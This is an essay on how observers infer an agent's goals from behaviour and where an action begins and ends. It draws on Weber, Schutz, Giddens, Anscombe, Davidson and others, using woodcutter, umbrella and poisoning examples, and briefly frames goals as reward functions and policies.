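# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, and the problem of where an action begins and ends

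## What an observer sees when someone acts

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour means working out what the agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program, and the observer is anyone who knows what the agent does but not what it plans. Much of the difficulty appears in an example that the German sociologist Max Weber used in the opening chapter of *Economy and Society*, published in 1921, after his death. A passer-by can see that a man is chopping wood, but not whether he is doing it for a wage, for his own stove or for exercise, because his movements look much the same in each case.

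Weber, in *Definition of Sociology*, an English extract from that chapter, used the woodcutter to distinguish two kinds of understanding. The passer-by has *direct observational understanding* of what the man is doing. He grasps it by watching him, just as he would grasp that someone is reaching for a knob to shut a door or aiming a gun at an animal. *Explanatory understanding* means grasping why. The observer gets it by placing the act in a "more inclusive context of meaning", usually some larger task to which the act belongs. If a woman writes down that two times two is four, anyone who can read knows what she has written. To know why she wrote it at that moment, one has to find out that she is, for example, balancing a ledger or setting out a scientific demonstration. The answer to "why" is then a larger piece of behaviour that includes the smaller one.

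That works for the ledger and for the man who chops to fill his woodshed. It works less well for another possibility on Weber's list, that the woodcutter is working off a fit of rage. Rage explains the chopping, but the chopping need not serve any larger task, and the man may not care what happens to the logs. An observer who assumes that every explanation names a goal will look at the growing pile of wood and infer a goal the man may not have.

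There is also some doubt about how much the passer-by sees. Weber thought we could understand someone reaching for the knob to shut a door just by looking. *The Phenomenology of the Social World by Alfred Schutz* (Roth, 2022), a summary of the Austrian philosopher and sociologist's 1932 book, describes a person turning a doorknob whose action could be any of several things. The person may be opening the door, but a locksmith may be checking the lock, and an actor may be rehearsing a scene. The wrist movement is the same in each case, so the plain description "she is opening the door" already includes a guess about what the movement is for. People don't notice making this guess because it is usually safe.

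### The basic terms

*Behaviour* covers everything an agent does, even a blink or the jerk of a knee. An *action* is behaviour guided by a plan devised in advance, considered while it is still going on. An *act* is the same behaviour considered as finished. A man with his axe halfway through a log is engaged in an action, which becomes an act once the log is split. Schutz (1945) draws both distinctions in *On Multiple Realities*. He also points out that only the finished act can be a success or a failure, since until then the same swings could belong to either.

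Weber defined action more loosely, as any behaviour to which the agent attaches a meaning, and he expressly included deliberately holding back. A woodcutter who lowers his axe and stands still until a hiker has gone by is therefore acting. He is not acting if he has merely drifted off into thought, though he would look the same from the path. Weber admitted that in practice nobody can draw a sharp line between meaningful action and mere reaction, and he thought much customary behaviour was on the border. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* also describes a middle region in Schutz's scheme, between bodily reflexes and planned undertakings like writing a book. It consists of spontaneous activity with no project behind it, such as noticing something in one's surroundings. The woodcutter turning his head at a noise would be an example. A full record of his morning contains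 all of these mixed together, and the observer has to decide which parts were guided by a plan.

Suppose he is chopping wood for his own stove. A warm kitchen is his *final end*. It is what this course of action is for, and within this course he does not seek it for the sake of anything further. No doubt he likes a warm kitchen because he likes to be comfortable, but the qualification "within this course" stops that regress. It also means that what counts as final depends on where one takes the course to end. The split logs are an *intermediate end*, which he aims at because they lead to the warm kitchen. The noise that wakes his neighbour is a *side effect*, a result he brings about without aiming at it. This is so even if he knew the neighbour was asleep. The morning's work produces logs, warmth and an angry neighbour, but nobody could tell from that list alone which he wanted as a final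 end, which he wanted as a means, and which he merely put up with.

An *action unit* is a stretch of behaviour that someone treats as one action, with a beginning and an end. When a man chops firewood, a unit could be one swing of the axe, the splitting of one log, the whole morning's work, or everything he does between September and March to keep his house warm. Either the agent or an observer may define the units. The agent has a plan with steps in it, while the observer has to divide what he sees in order to describe it, and they may choose different boundaries.

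The last two terms come from the mathematical treatment of the subject. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. The woodcutter's policy might be to chop if the woodbox is less than half full and the day is dry, and otherwise to stay indoors. If he is less regular, his policy might give a 90% chance that he chops under those conditions. A policy covers situations that have not yet come up, so it is more than a record of what he has done, but it does not include his reasons.

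A *reward function* represents an agent's goals formally. It assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, or to each step it takes, and the agent is treated as pursuing the largest total over time. Suppose the woodcutter's reward function gives +1 for every hour in a warm kitchen and −1 for every hour of chopping. If an hour's chopping keeps the kitchen warm for four hours, going out gives a total of 4 − 1 = 3 and staying in gives 0, so an agent who pursues the largest total will chop. If the wood is so damp that an hour's chopping provides only half an hour of warmth, going out gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so he stays in. The woodcutter need never have thought of a number. The observer uses the reward function to state a hypothesis about his goals precisely enough to work out what he would do. However, a quite different reward function, such as one that rewarded him for logs and ignored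 warmth, might send him out on exactly the same days.

### Which stretch of behaviour, and which goal

An observer has to decide which stretch of behaviour counts as one action and which goal explains it. These two questions are easy to confuse because everyday phrases such as "he's getting the firewood in" describe both the action and the goal. But people can agree about one and disagree about the other. Two neighbours watching a man chop wood may both treat the morning's chopping as a single action, while one thinks he is stocking his shed and the other thinks he is earning a wage. Two others may agree that he is working for a wage but disagree about whether the action is today's shift or the whole contract to clear the slope.

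An observer watching a man split logs has to decide where his action begins and ends and what his goal is, and each answer depends on the other. If the unit is a single swing, the obvious goal is to split the log. If it is the whole morning, the goal looks like a full woodshed, and splitting the log is a step towards it. If it is the whole winter, filling the woodshed is also a step towards a larger goal. The choice of unit therefore does much to determine which goals the observer considers. But the observer needs some idea of the goal to choose the unit. If the man works for a wage, the action continues until he collects his money and doesn't include what happens to the wood afterwards. If he is heating his house, it includes carrying the logs indoors, and pay is irrelevant. If he wants exercise, it ends when he is tired, even with a log half split. Pausing to sharpen the axe is fairly clearly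 part of the action in the first two cases, but in the third only if a blunt axe gives a worse workout. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *What You Always Wanted to Know about Alfred Schutz*, Schutz complained that sociologists of Weber's school chose their segment of action arbitrarily, without regard to what the agent meant by it.

In daily life, people guess an agent's goal and where the action begins and ends together, and change the guess when something does not fit. A passer-by who assumes that someone's logs are for firewood, then sees a company lorry arrive to collect them, revises his idea of both the goal and the action. How well this works depends a good deal on what the observer can see.

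### Three observers

Weber wrote that an interpretation of someone's behaviour, however clear it seems, remains only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone has checked it against what actually happens. One of his reasons was that the same outward behaviour can come from very different or even directly opposed motives. Another was that people often act on several conflicting impulses at once, and an observer who understands them all may still not know their relative strength.

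Different observers can make different checks. Eberle (2014), in *Methodological Implications of Phenomenological Life-World Analysis*, reports that Schutz's notes for an unfinished last book distinguished the agent who explains himself, the partner who interacts with him, the uninvolved onlooker, and the scientist. These categories reflect each person's relation to the agent, but sorting observers by the evidence they have is more useful for asking how far behaviour determines goals.

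The *single-episode observer* sees one finished stretch of behaviour and its results. Examples are a historian studying one battle and someone watching a film clip of the woodcutter's morning. The characteristic mistake, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Schutz, is to take the outcome of an act for its motive. Events may have forced the agent to change his plan, or the result may be the opposite of what he intended. If the clip ends with a log rolling downhill and breaking a fence, the broken fence is the most striking thing in it but very likely wasn't part of the woodcutter's plan.

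As a last resort, the observer can check a guess with what Weber called an "imaginary experiment", which means mentally removing one link in the chain of motives and working out what would probably have happened without it. For example, would the woodcutter have come if nobody had been paying him? Weber called the procedure dangerous and uncertain, and the answer does depend on the observer's own assumptions about woodcutters. His historical example was the historian Eduard Meyer's claim that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea did much to shape Greek culture and, through it, Western culture. Nobody can rerun the wars with the Persians winning, so the best available check is to look at how the Persians behaved in places where they did win, such as Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor. Weber thought that even this comparison must remain unsatisfactory in some respects.

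Borrowing those other cases brings Meyer's readers closer to the position of the *many-situations observer*, who sees how the agent behaves as circumstances vary. This observer is much better placed to infer the agent's goals. If the woodcutter stops whenever his shed is full, he seems to be cutting wood for his stove. If he carries on with a full shed but never turns up when the company is not paying, the wage seems to be his reason. Weber's rule for such comparisons was to gather as many cases as possible that differ in the one decisive point but are otherwise alike. He was satisfied with the result where cases were plentiful, as with Gresham's law, according to which undervalued coins drop out of circulation. The law makes sense as rational behaviour, since people keep the coins that are worth more than their face value and spend the others, and statistics on which coins disappeared confirm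 it.

At the limit, an observer of this kind would know the agent's whole policy. Actual observers know much less, because they see only the situations that happen to arise. Imagine that every weekday the woodcutter chops, draws his pay, and takes home a sack of offcuts for the stove. Someone could watch him for ten years and learn no more about whether he comes for the pay or the offcuts than they had learned in the first week.

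The *intervening observer* can change the situation or question the agent. She might stop his pay for a week, or have a load of dry logs delivered to his door, and see whether he still turns up. Unlike the observer who only watches, she chooses which situations occur, so she can separate two motives that ordinarily occur together. Weber thought that experiments on people could be done accurately only in a few special cases.

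Asking an agent about his goal is easier than inferring it from his behaviour. Roth, in setting out Schutz's view, contrasts listening to a friend with reading the friend's letter. The listener has the friend's tone of voice and gestures, and can also ask a question, which immediately changes the situation. In the passage about arbitrary segments, Schutz has the observer ask the woodcutter what he is doing and learn that he works for a lumber company, which the observer could not have learned by counting axe blows. The answer is only as reliable as the woodcutter's honesty and self-knowledge. Weber warned that conscious motives may hide the real driving force of an action even from the agent, so that sincere self-analysis has "only a relative value".

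Inferring a goal *from behaviour alone* means inferring it as either the single-episode observer or the many-situations observer would. Both can watch whatever the agent happens to do, for as long and as closely as they like, but they cannot change his circumstances or question him. In the woodcutter's case, they cannot stop his pay or ask him what the wood is for.

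## The agent's plan as what makes many movements one action

An onlooker who can't question the woodcutter or stop his pay still has to decide where the man's action begins and ends. In *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (German 1932, English 1967), Schutz argued that the woodcutter's own plan settles this. An onlooker who ignores the plan can still call some stretch of movement an action, but on Schutz's view he has no good grounds for choosing that stretch over any other.

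Weber defined action as behaviour to which the agent attaches a meaning, but he did not explain what this involves or when the agent does it. Schutz developed the argument to fill that gap. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1993), in *New Rules of Sociological Method*, sets out Schutz's answer and then rejects much of it.

### From movements to a single action

A man swinging an axe is usually thinking about the log, not about his own chopping. To consider the chopping, he has to "stop and think", a phrase Schutz borrowed from the American philosopher John Dewey, and by then he is considering swings he has already made. Schutz inferred that people can't attach a meaning to an action while absorbed in it, but only when they look at the behaviour as something finished.

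Taken by itself, this would imply that the woodcutter doesn't know what he is doing until he has finished, which is absurd. Schutz answered that the woodcutter had already looked at the finished act in imagination before he started, by picturing the shed full. Schutz described this as thinking in the future perfect tense, as in "by noon I will have filled the shed". He called the finished act, as the agent imagines it in advance, the *project*. A project is not enough for an action, since a man can picture a full woodshed without intending to fill it. The project also leaves out many details, such as which log the woodcutter will split first and how many swings it will take, and he may never fill the shed.

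The woodcutter fetches logs, splits them, sharpens the axe and scratches his nose. Sharpening the axe is part of the action even though it takes him away from the block, whereas a scratch between two swings is not. Schutz's explanation was that the sharpening helps to bring about the finished act the man has pictured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a project guiding a series of "sub-acts" spread out in time. The sub-acts can be far apart, as in an example Giddens mentions when summarising Schutz, where someone puts down a novel to go out to work. Her project of finishing the book lies dormant all day, and she resumes it in the evening. Other actions can therefore interrupt a single action for eight hours, and an observer who divided her day into consecutive blocks would never identify her reading as one action.

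The onlooker, however, sees only the part of the action that the agent has already performed. Halfway through the morning, he can see forty split logs and a raised axe. If he reports that the man is filling his shed, he has inferred the rest. In *Common-Sense and Scientific Interpretation of Human Action*, Schutz (1962) borrows a similar point about ordinary objects from the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who held that people add imagined perceptions to what they actually perceive. Someone who sees the front of a house, for example, assumes it has a back. He can check this by walking round the house, but the onlooker has no such way to observe the woodcutter's plan.

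The observer also doesn't see the plans that the woodcutter considers and drops. As Schutz noted, a person working on a mathematical problem in his head can scrap the attempt and start again without changing anything in the world. With bodily work, the agent can at best reverse the effects, and he will still have done it. A record of the woodcutter's behaviour therefore includes the logs he split by mistake but leaves out the plans he rejected before acting on them.

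This is why Schutz complained that Weber's school chose its segments of action arbitrarily. Even "chopping wood", which Weber thought a passer-by could simply see, is an interpretation, like "opening the door". An observer who describes only the separate blows of the axe may sound more objective, but he has still chosen a segment, and the woodcutter may not think of his work as a series of blows.

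A physiologist who measures the strain on the man's shoulder has an excellent reason to take one swing as her unit. Her choice is arbitrary only as an account of what the man is after. Schutz's argument also leaves room for lucky or well-informed guesses, so a passer-by who assumes that the man is filling his shed may have the boundaries exactly right. The argument supports the claim that the man's plan determines whether such a guess is right, but it doesn't settle whether behaviour can reveal the plan.

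The Mises Institute column on Schutz draws a stronger conclusion from the same passage. It argues that anyone who hopes to explain human action purely by physical causes must first pick out the actions, and that they cannot do so without mentioning people's ends. This is a fair objection to someone who proposes to start only from a film of moving bodies. It has less force against someone who thinks a plan is itself a physical state of the brain, because that person can also use plans to pick out the actions.

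### What the agent is aiming at and what led to it

Schutz also divided motives into two kinds, and one of his examples was a person who opens an umbrella in the rain. Asked why, she can say "to stay dry" or "because it's raining". Staying dry is her *in-order-to motive*, the state of affairs she is trying to bring about. It comes from her project and lies in the future when she acts. The rain is part of her *because motive*, whatever led her to form the project. That lies in the past, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can discover it only by looking back at what came before her decision. Everyday speech blurs the distinction, since "because I want to stay dry" begins with "because" but names a goal.

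Seeing rain is not enough to make someone open an umbrella. In a passage that Giddens quotes, Schutz wrote that seeing the rain is not in itself connected with the thought that wet clothes are unpleasant. The woman who opens her umbrella makes that connection from past experience. A small child who has never minded being wet can see the same rain and leave the umbrella shut.

Giddens complained that Schutz's "because motives" group together different kinds of things. The woman with the umbrella reasons, however quickly, from rain to wet clothes to a way of preventing them. Another of Schutz's examples is a man who becomes a murderer through the influence of his companions, who may have changed him in ways that play no part in his reasoning. Giddens therefore wanted a separate category for an agent's reasons, which in the umbrella case means her knowledge that a suitably shaped object above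 the head keeps the rain off. The complaint seems right, and it matters to an observer, who can predict from her reason that she will leave the umbrella shut in a covered arcade. He can predict far less from knowing that someone fell into bad company.

An observer can tell how far the action extends only from the in-order-to motive. If the woman wants to stay dry, her action lasts until she reaches shelter or the rain stops, and the first drops on her sleeve are not part of it. But a passer-by can see the rain and not her goal, so he has to infer the goal from the rain. With umbrellas, this inference is nearly always right.

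The observer has much weaker grounds if he infers the goal from the result, as with the log that broke the fence. If a gust turns the umbrella inside out and tips a pint of water down the woman's neck, nobody concludes that she opened it to get wet, because everybody knows what umbrellas are for. When the behaviour is unfamiliar, the observer lacks that knowledge, and he may mistake an accidental result for the goal and think he has discovered something. The result reveals the goal only when the finished act matches the project, and he can't tell whether it does unless he already has some idea of the project.

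A milder version of the same mistake makes sensible people look foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schutz's point that economic decisions can seem irrational afterwards to someone who forgets how little the agent knew at the time. The woodcutter made his plan in October, when nobody knew that the winter would be mild. An observer who forgets this and finds the shed still half full in April may decide that the man can't plan, or that he simply enjoys chopping.

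The difference in tense does provide one firm rule, which is that nobody can aim to affect something already over. Schutz used this against Weber, who had written of people orienting their actions to the past behaviour of others. Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's window because the neighbour broke one of his last week. The earlier breakage is his "because" motive, but his goal, whether to hurt the neighbour or to deter him from doing it again, must be in the future. An observer can therefore rule out past events as goals, even when they explain the behaviour well.

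### Asking, watching and relying on types

Schutz's most direct remedy was to ask the man, who turns out to work for a lumber company. His answer names his employer, but the questioner has to infer that he is chopping for a wage, and she still doesn't know whether his action ends with this tree, with the shift or with the contract. She can ask further questions, but he will answer each one by looking back at his plan from some later point, and people tend to remember their plans as tidier than they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a favourite example of Schutz's, taken from the French philosopher Henri Bergson. A person recalls a decision as a choice between two clear options, when in fact he had wavered among several and kept altering them.

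An observer can judge an agent's plan better if she has been with him from the start. Schutz called people *consociates* if they are physically present to one another and live through the same stretch of time. Someone who has breakfast with the woodcutter may hear him decide to fill the shed, watch him do it, and see whether he looks pleased at the end. Because she knew his project beforehand, she can compare the outcome with it, and she can correct her idea of him as soon as he does something unexpected. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, her experience of the morning never wholly coincides with his. Much of her advantage comes from hearing him talk, and a companion who arrived at ten o'clock and never spoke with him would be little better off than the onlooker on the path.

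People who know the woodcutter only through letters or reports, or who live after his death, have to rely on *types*, which are general pictures of what a certain kind of person usually wants. The lumber company's accountant has never met him and assumes that he wants his pay, as paid woodcutters do. Schutz thought that everyone relies on types in ordinary life and that social scientists do so more deliberately. The risk of misunderstanding a person is greater the more anonymous he is.

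Schutz offered tests for a type. It should fit past experience and whatever else the observer knows about the agent. He also required that the agent himself could understand the description in everyday terms, a condition Giddens found unclear. These tests exclude some bad guesses, but they can't establish whether the woodcutter is working for a wage or for firewood, because plenty of men have chopped wood for each purpose and he would understand either description.

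In the master's thesis *The Limitations of Phenomenological Sociology*, Price (1972) traced a related problem to Schutz's theory of concepts. On Price's reading, Schutz explained general terms by the mental objects that correspond to them. Price objected that if a person's mental image of a tree is of a pine, the image alone won't explain why he also calls an oak a tree. Price concluded that Schutz had no satisfactory way of determining whether a type applies to a given social situation, and that Weber's assumptions were a better basis for sociology. Schutz could perhaps give up that theory of concepts and keep his types, but a picture of the typical paid woodcutter still wouldn't help anyone find him among several men who all swing their axes in the same way.

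### Changed plans, habits and plans within plans

Schutz's argument works best for a man who makes one plan and carries it out. Suppose instead that the woodcutter starts at eight, intending to fill his shed. At ten a neighbour offers to buy all the logs, and the woodcutter agrees and goes on chopping exactly as before. Schutz allowed that an agent can modify an action while it is under way, although the part already done stays done. It is less clear how many actions the woodcutter performed that morning. If his original plan defines the action, he abandoned that action at ten, although he kept chopping. If the new plan defines it, his early swings were part of a sale he hadn't yet thought of. The least strained answer is that he performed two actions, with the boundary at ten, and used the logs from the first for the second. Anyone watching from the path would have put the boundary elsewhere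 or seen none, because his chopping didn't change at ten.

That answer would be useless if every adjustment started a new action. A woodcutter who meets a knot and turns the log round has also changed what he is doing. But projects leave many details open. He had not pictured how he would deal with knots, so turning the log fills in a detail, whereas selling the wood replaces the picture of the full shed. If he decides at ten that half a shed will do, we can't use this distinction to decide whether he has adopted a new project or settled for less of the old one.

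Habits are harder to account for. Schutz classed habitual behaviour, along with traditional and emotional behaviour, as conduct that means something to the agent but need not have a project behind it. Suppose the woodcutter locks his shed every evening without thinking. On Schutz's definition this isn't an action, so no project can explain why walking over, turning the key and pocketing it belong together, though they plainly do. The same applies if he chops in a rage and pictures no result. The quarrel that enraged him is a because motive of a sort, but no plan marks where the episode begins and ends.

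Leaving habits out also makes one of Schutz's broader claims less impressive. The Mises Institute column reports that he sided with the economist Ludwig von Mises, against Weber, in holding that all human action has an end and uses means the agent thinks suitable. If behaviour without a project doesn't count as action, this is close to true by definition.

Giddens thought it a mistake to deny that habits have purposes. Nobody asks a woman at dinner why she salts her food, but only because everyone already knows her purpose; they would ask if she used talcum powder. He counted an act as intentional if the agent knows or believes that it can be expected to have a certain result, and uses that knowledge to produce that result. The agent need not have the result in mind at the time. By this test, the woodcutter locks his shed intentionally, and a good deal of animal behaviour is intentional too.

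Schutz could explain some of this by allowing that a plan can survive as a routine. The woodcutter once worked out how to secure the shed and has followed the same plan ever since, so each evening's locking up is one action because of a project he formed years ago. That seems reasonable for locking a shed, but it is harder to believe of habits that people pick up by imitation and never planned, such as the way a man carries his axe or greets his neighbours.

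When an agent has plans inside larger plans, there are too many projects to single out one action. The woodcutter pictures this log in two halves, the shed full by noon and the house warm until spring, and each project ties together a different stretch of behaviour. Giddens called this a hierarchy of purposes. A person who writes a sentence is also writing a book, and an end under one description is a means within the wider project. *Schütz and Marx on Action* claims that Schutz's definition requires a biographical view of human agency, and that contemporary analytic philosophers of action have ignored this view. If so, a full account of the woodcutter's morning might have to include how it fits into his life.

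Because the man's projects are nested, an observer who knows his plan can only partly settle where an action begins and ends. He can use the plan to reject units that match no project at any level, such as everything the man did between 9.14 and 9.20, but not to choose between the log, the shed and the winter, because the man planned all three. He may still be able to identify the man's goals, as long as he specifies the level.

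### Whether action comes in units at all

Giddens objected that there are no ready-made units of action for the plan to supply. He described action as a continuous flow of experience in which people monitor and adjust what they are doing. They divide the flow into separate acts only when they or someone else pays attention to it. Asking a person her purpose therefore cuts into the flow at a point the questioner chooses. For this reason, Giddens preferred to speak of "purposive behaviour" rather than "purpose", a noun he thought misleading because it suggests that a life is a string of separate aims. He thought a person only rarely has one clear end that organises everything she is doing, as when a competitive game completely absorbs her.

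Giddens also denied that purposes identify acts. If someone asks what the man on the hillside is doing, an observer can truthfully reply that he is bringing down a metal implement on wood, chopping logs, doing his job or having fun. The best reply depends on who is asking and what they already know. People can also perform most kinds of act without intending to. Suicide requires intent, but a woman who switches on a light can alert a prowler without knowing that he is there. If Giddens is right on both points, the woodcutter's way of dividing up his morning looks no better founded than the onlooker's.

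Schutz also thought that people live through their actions without dividing them, and Giddens credits him with separating the general nature of action from how people sort it into acts. They differ over when the dividing happens. For Giddens, people may look ahead as they act, but action doesn't require it. On Schutz's account, the woodcutter draws one boundary before he lifts the axe, by picturing the shed full, and this affects what he does afterwards. He fetches more logs if he runs short, goes back to work after lunch if there is still space, and stops when there is none. If a passer-by decides that the action ended at ten, that doesn't affect what the woodcutter does. The woodcutter's division of the morning is therefore a better guide to his goal, since it helps produce the behaviour that both of them are dividing.

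Giddens's own account seems to need something similar. A person who monitors what he is doing has to compare it with something, and a picture of the finished result is an obvious candidate. An onlooker can see signs of this comparison when the man corrects himself, resumes after interruptions and eventually stops. The signs are imperfect, because if he stops at noon he may have filled the shed, run out of logs or hurt his back.

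The claim about identifying acts is a weaker objection to Schutz, because he can accept it. Giddens himself treated "What is he doing?" and "What is he intending to do?" as different questions, and said that anyone looking for a person's reasons or motives has to decide what that person was intending. An observer inferring the woodcutter's goals is asking about his intentions. She can grant that he is doing his job, having fun and waking the neighbour, and still want to know which of these he is trying to do.

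Schutz would have to concede in return that his argument applies only to behaviour that the agent planned. Neither he nor Giddens settled how much of an ordinary day that covers, which is an empirical question. Giddens's point about attention also counts against asking the agent what he is doing, because the question may prompt him to form a plan he didn't have before. Suppose that the woodcutter has been chopping since eight, partly from habit and partly because the logs were there, with no particular result in mind. At ten someone asks what he is doing. He looks at the pile, says that he is filling the shed, and may then spend the rest of the day filling it.

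## One action under many descriptions, and when it ends

Giddens pointed out that an observer can truthfully describe the man on the hillside as swinging a metal implement, chopping logs or doing his job. It isn't obvious whether the man is doing three things or one thing that fits three descriptions. English-speaking philosophers have argued about this since the late 1950s, mostly using examples of killing.

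### The man at the pump

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard example in *Intention* (1957). A man is moving his arm up and down, working a pump that is filling a household's drinking-water cistern with poisoned water. He knows about the poison and hopes that better people will come to power once the household is dead.

If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. He is pumping because he is filling the cistern, and he is filling the cistern because he is poisoning the household. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that each reply is a further description of what he is already doing, and that repeating the question "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. Anscombe called them A, B, C and D. Each description after A gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and D, the poisoning, is also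 an intention with which he does everything described earlier. The order runs only one way, since he moves his arm in order to pump and would pump in order to move his arm only if he wanted the exercise.

Many other true descriptions are not part of the series. The man may be scaring a squirrel, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page, mentions someone who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. If a passer-by asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can only say that he didn't know he was. Anscombe therefore held that an action is intentional *under a description*. His sawing is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but unintentional under "sawing Smith's plank", though both describe the same action.

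The same reasoning led Anscombe to count one action at the pump. The man fills the cistern just by working the handle, and he poisons the household just by filling the cistern. Anscombe asked how moving an arm up and down can be an act of poisoning. The circumstances make it one. If the water were clean, the same movement would only fill the cistern.

If asked why he is poisoning the household, the man will say that he wants better people in power. Unlike his earlier answers, this one refers to a future result and gives only the intention with which he is acting now. Nobody at the pump would say that he is changing the government. The reason seems to be how much still has to go right. Once the cistern is full, the household only has to drink from it, whereas a change of government depends on what many other people do after the deaths. The line isn't sharp, and "he is bringing down the government"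 would sound much more natural if the new ministers were waiting in the next room.

An observer could therefore list everything the man is doing at the pump, correctly and in the right order, and still leave out his final goal.

### Stretching a description to take in results

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed in 1965 that people can describe what someone did more or less broadly, and he called this the *accordion effect*. Suppose Jones turns a key, which opens a door, which startles Smith, who dies of fright. A speaker can squeeze the description down to "Jones turned the key" and treat everything else as consequences, or stretch it to "Jones killed Smith", which makes the death part of what Jones did.

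The philosopher Donald Davidson took up the idea in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He thought the accordion effect was a mark of agency, because people don't treat the effects of other events the same way. If Jones swings a bat and hits a ball that breaks a window, people say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did.

For the effect to apply, the agent must have done something intentionally, but what he did intentionally need not resemble the result. In one of Davidson's examples, a naval officer presses a button to have a steward bring him a cup of tea. The button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, so the officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the *Bismarck* would still have gone down, but he would not have sunk it.

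"He sank the *Bismarck*" therefore implies that the officer did something intentionally, but it doesn't reveal that he wanted tea. Verbs such as "sink", "kill" and "offend" describe an action together with its result, which makes it easy to mistake the result for the goal.

Feinberg also wrote of puffing out an action to include an effect, which Davidson thought was a mistake. If Jones's action included Smith's death, it would last longer than the turning of the key, and one event can't have two durations. Davidson concluded that only the description expands to include the effect, not the action itself.

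### One act or several

Davidson gave the example of a queen who kills the king by emptying a vial of poison into his ear. He argued that her moving her hand and her killing the king are the same action. If the hand movement caused a separate action of killing, she would have caused herself to kill the king, and it would make sense to ask what she still had to do after moving her hand. But she had nothing left to do, because the poison then killed him.

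His positive argument was that the movement of her hand caused the king's death, so in moving her hand she did something that caused his death. Doing something that causes a death is the same as causing a death, and in a case like this one, causing a death is killing. Her killing of the king is therefore the same event as the movement of her hand, and it took no longer. Davidson generalised this into the claim that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". He later conceded in a note that this sentence is misleading out of context. On Davidson's argument, someone who moves the earth does no more than move his body, though he seems to do more.

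Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counted a distinct act for each property the agent exemplifies. Moving one's arm, pumping and poisoning are different properties, so the man at the pump performs at least three acts. They are connected, because he poisons the household *by* pumping and pumps *by* moving his arm. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, points out that this connection can't be causal. Flipping a switch causes the light to come on, but it doesn't cause the person to turn on the light. Goldman called the connection *level-generation* and tried to set out the different ways a simple act, in given circumstances, gives rise to further ones.

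His followers can challenge Davidson and Anscombe by swapping one description for another. It seems true that the man's moving of his arm caused the poisoning of the household. If his moving of his arm *is* his poisoning of the household, we should be able to swap the phrases and conclude that his moving of his arm caused itself. Davidson's good reply was that the arm movement caused the household to be poisoned but did not cause the man's act of poisoning them. A similar swap implies that the arm movement happened before itself. Anscombe thought that swapping descriptions in such sentences might turn a truth into a falsehood. Another possible reply is that the results are odd but not false, like the statement that a man married his widow.

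*Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency* discusses a harder case. John Wilkes Booth pulled the trigger with his finger and shot Abraham Lincoln with a pistol, but he didn't shoot Lincoln with his finger. If pulling the trigger and shooting Lincoln were one event, it is hard to see how only one of them could be done with a finger. The paper still defends the view that Booth performed a single action. Davidson handled some similar puzzles by separating an action from the events it causes. A man may turn the crank of a large catapult quickly but arm it slowly, and Davidson held that his one action was quick and its effect slow. He admitted that this doesn't always work. Someone who swims the English Channel in record time has made a fast swim but a slow crossing, and there is no separate effect that could be slow.

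Goldman's way of counting has its own problems, and they look worse. If the man smiles as he pumps at noon, he has performed three pumpings, because pumping, pumping while smiling and pumping at noon are different properties. Anyone who counts this way also can't infer from the man's pumping having occurred at noon that it was the same thing as his pumping at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of the view can probably only accept such consequences. Anscombe compared multiplying acts to treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens.

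Most of Goldman's extra acts don't help an observer infer goals. The man at the pump may have wanted to poison the household, but smiling while he did it was very unlikely to be part of his goal.

### A shot on Monday and a death on Wednesday

These ways of counting lead to different views about when an action ends. Suppose a gunman shoots a man on Monday and dies of a heart attack on Tuesday, and the victim dies of the wound on Wednesday. In "The Time of a Killing" (1971), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked when the killing takes place in such a case. According to Bennett's "Shooting, Killing, and Dying" (1973), she held that no short answer is fully satisfactory. "On Monday" suggests that the victim died on Monday, while "on Wednesday" suggests that the gunman acted on Wednesday, when he was already dead.

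If the killing is the same event as the shooting, as Davidson held, it ended on Monday. He accepted that on Tuesday the gunman had already killed a man who was still alive. He thought this sounds wrong mainly because people don't usually call something a killing until they know somebody has died. He approved of the remark that Hamlet, dying of poison, avenged his own murder when he killed the king. Thomson and Bennett were reluctant to believe that Hamlet fought a sword-fight after he had been murdered.

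In 1985 Davidson gave a different answer. He still thought there was one action, which took place on Monday. But he now held that "the gunman killed the victim" describes two events, something the gunman did and the victim's death, and means that the first caused the second. No single date therefore answers "When did he kill him?" A full answer is that the gunman fired on Monday and the victim died on Wednesday.

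This seems to be the best treatment of the puzzle, and it also works for the question of where an action takes place. Davidson recalled a case in which two men, Thomas and Humphries, had been drinking on an Irish ship bound for Dublin. They fought, and Humphries went overboard and was lost. An Irish court convicted Thomas of manslaughter, and his lawyer appealed, arguing that the death had occurred in the sea, outside the court's jurisdiction. The appeal failed, rightly in Davidson's opinion, because all of Thomas's actions took place on board.

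Bennett agreed that there was only one action and it was over on Monday, but he thought it *became* a killing on Wednesday, because an event can acquire new characteristics after it has finished. Richard Wagner's mother gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal* in 1813, but that description of the birth didn't fit until about 1880, when he composed the opera. Similarly, prosecutors may charge a gunman with assault and change the charge to homicide if the victim dies.

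On Bennett's account, someone who said "he is killing him" as the gun went off on Monday would have been wrong, because the victim did not die until Wednesday. But Thomson held that the gunman is killing his victim while he shoots him. Bennett also has to accept a strange consequence: from Wednesday onwards, people can truly say that the killing took place two days before the victim died, although he explains well why nobody could say so on Tuesday.

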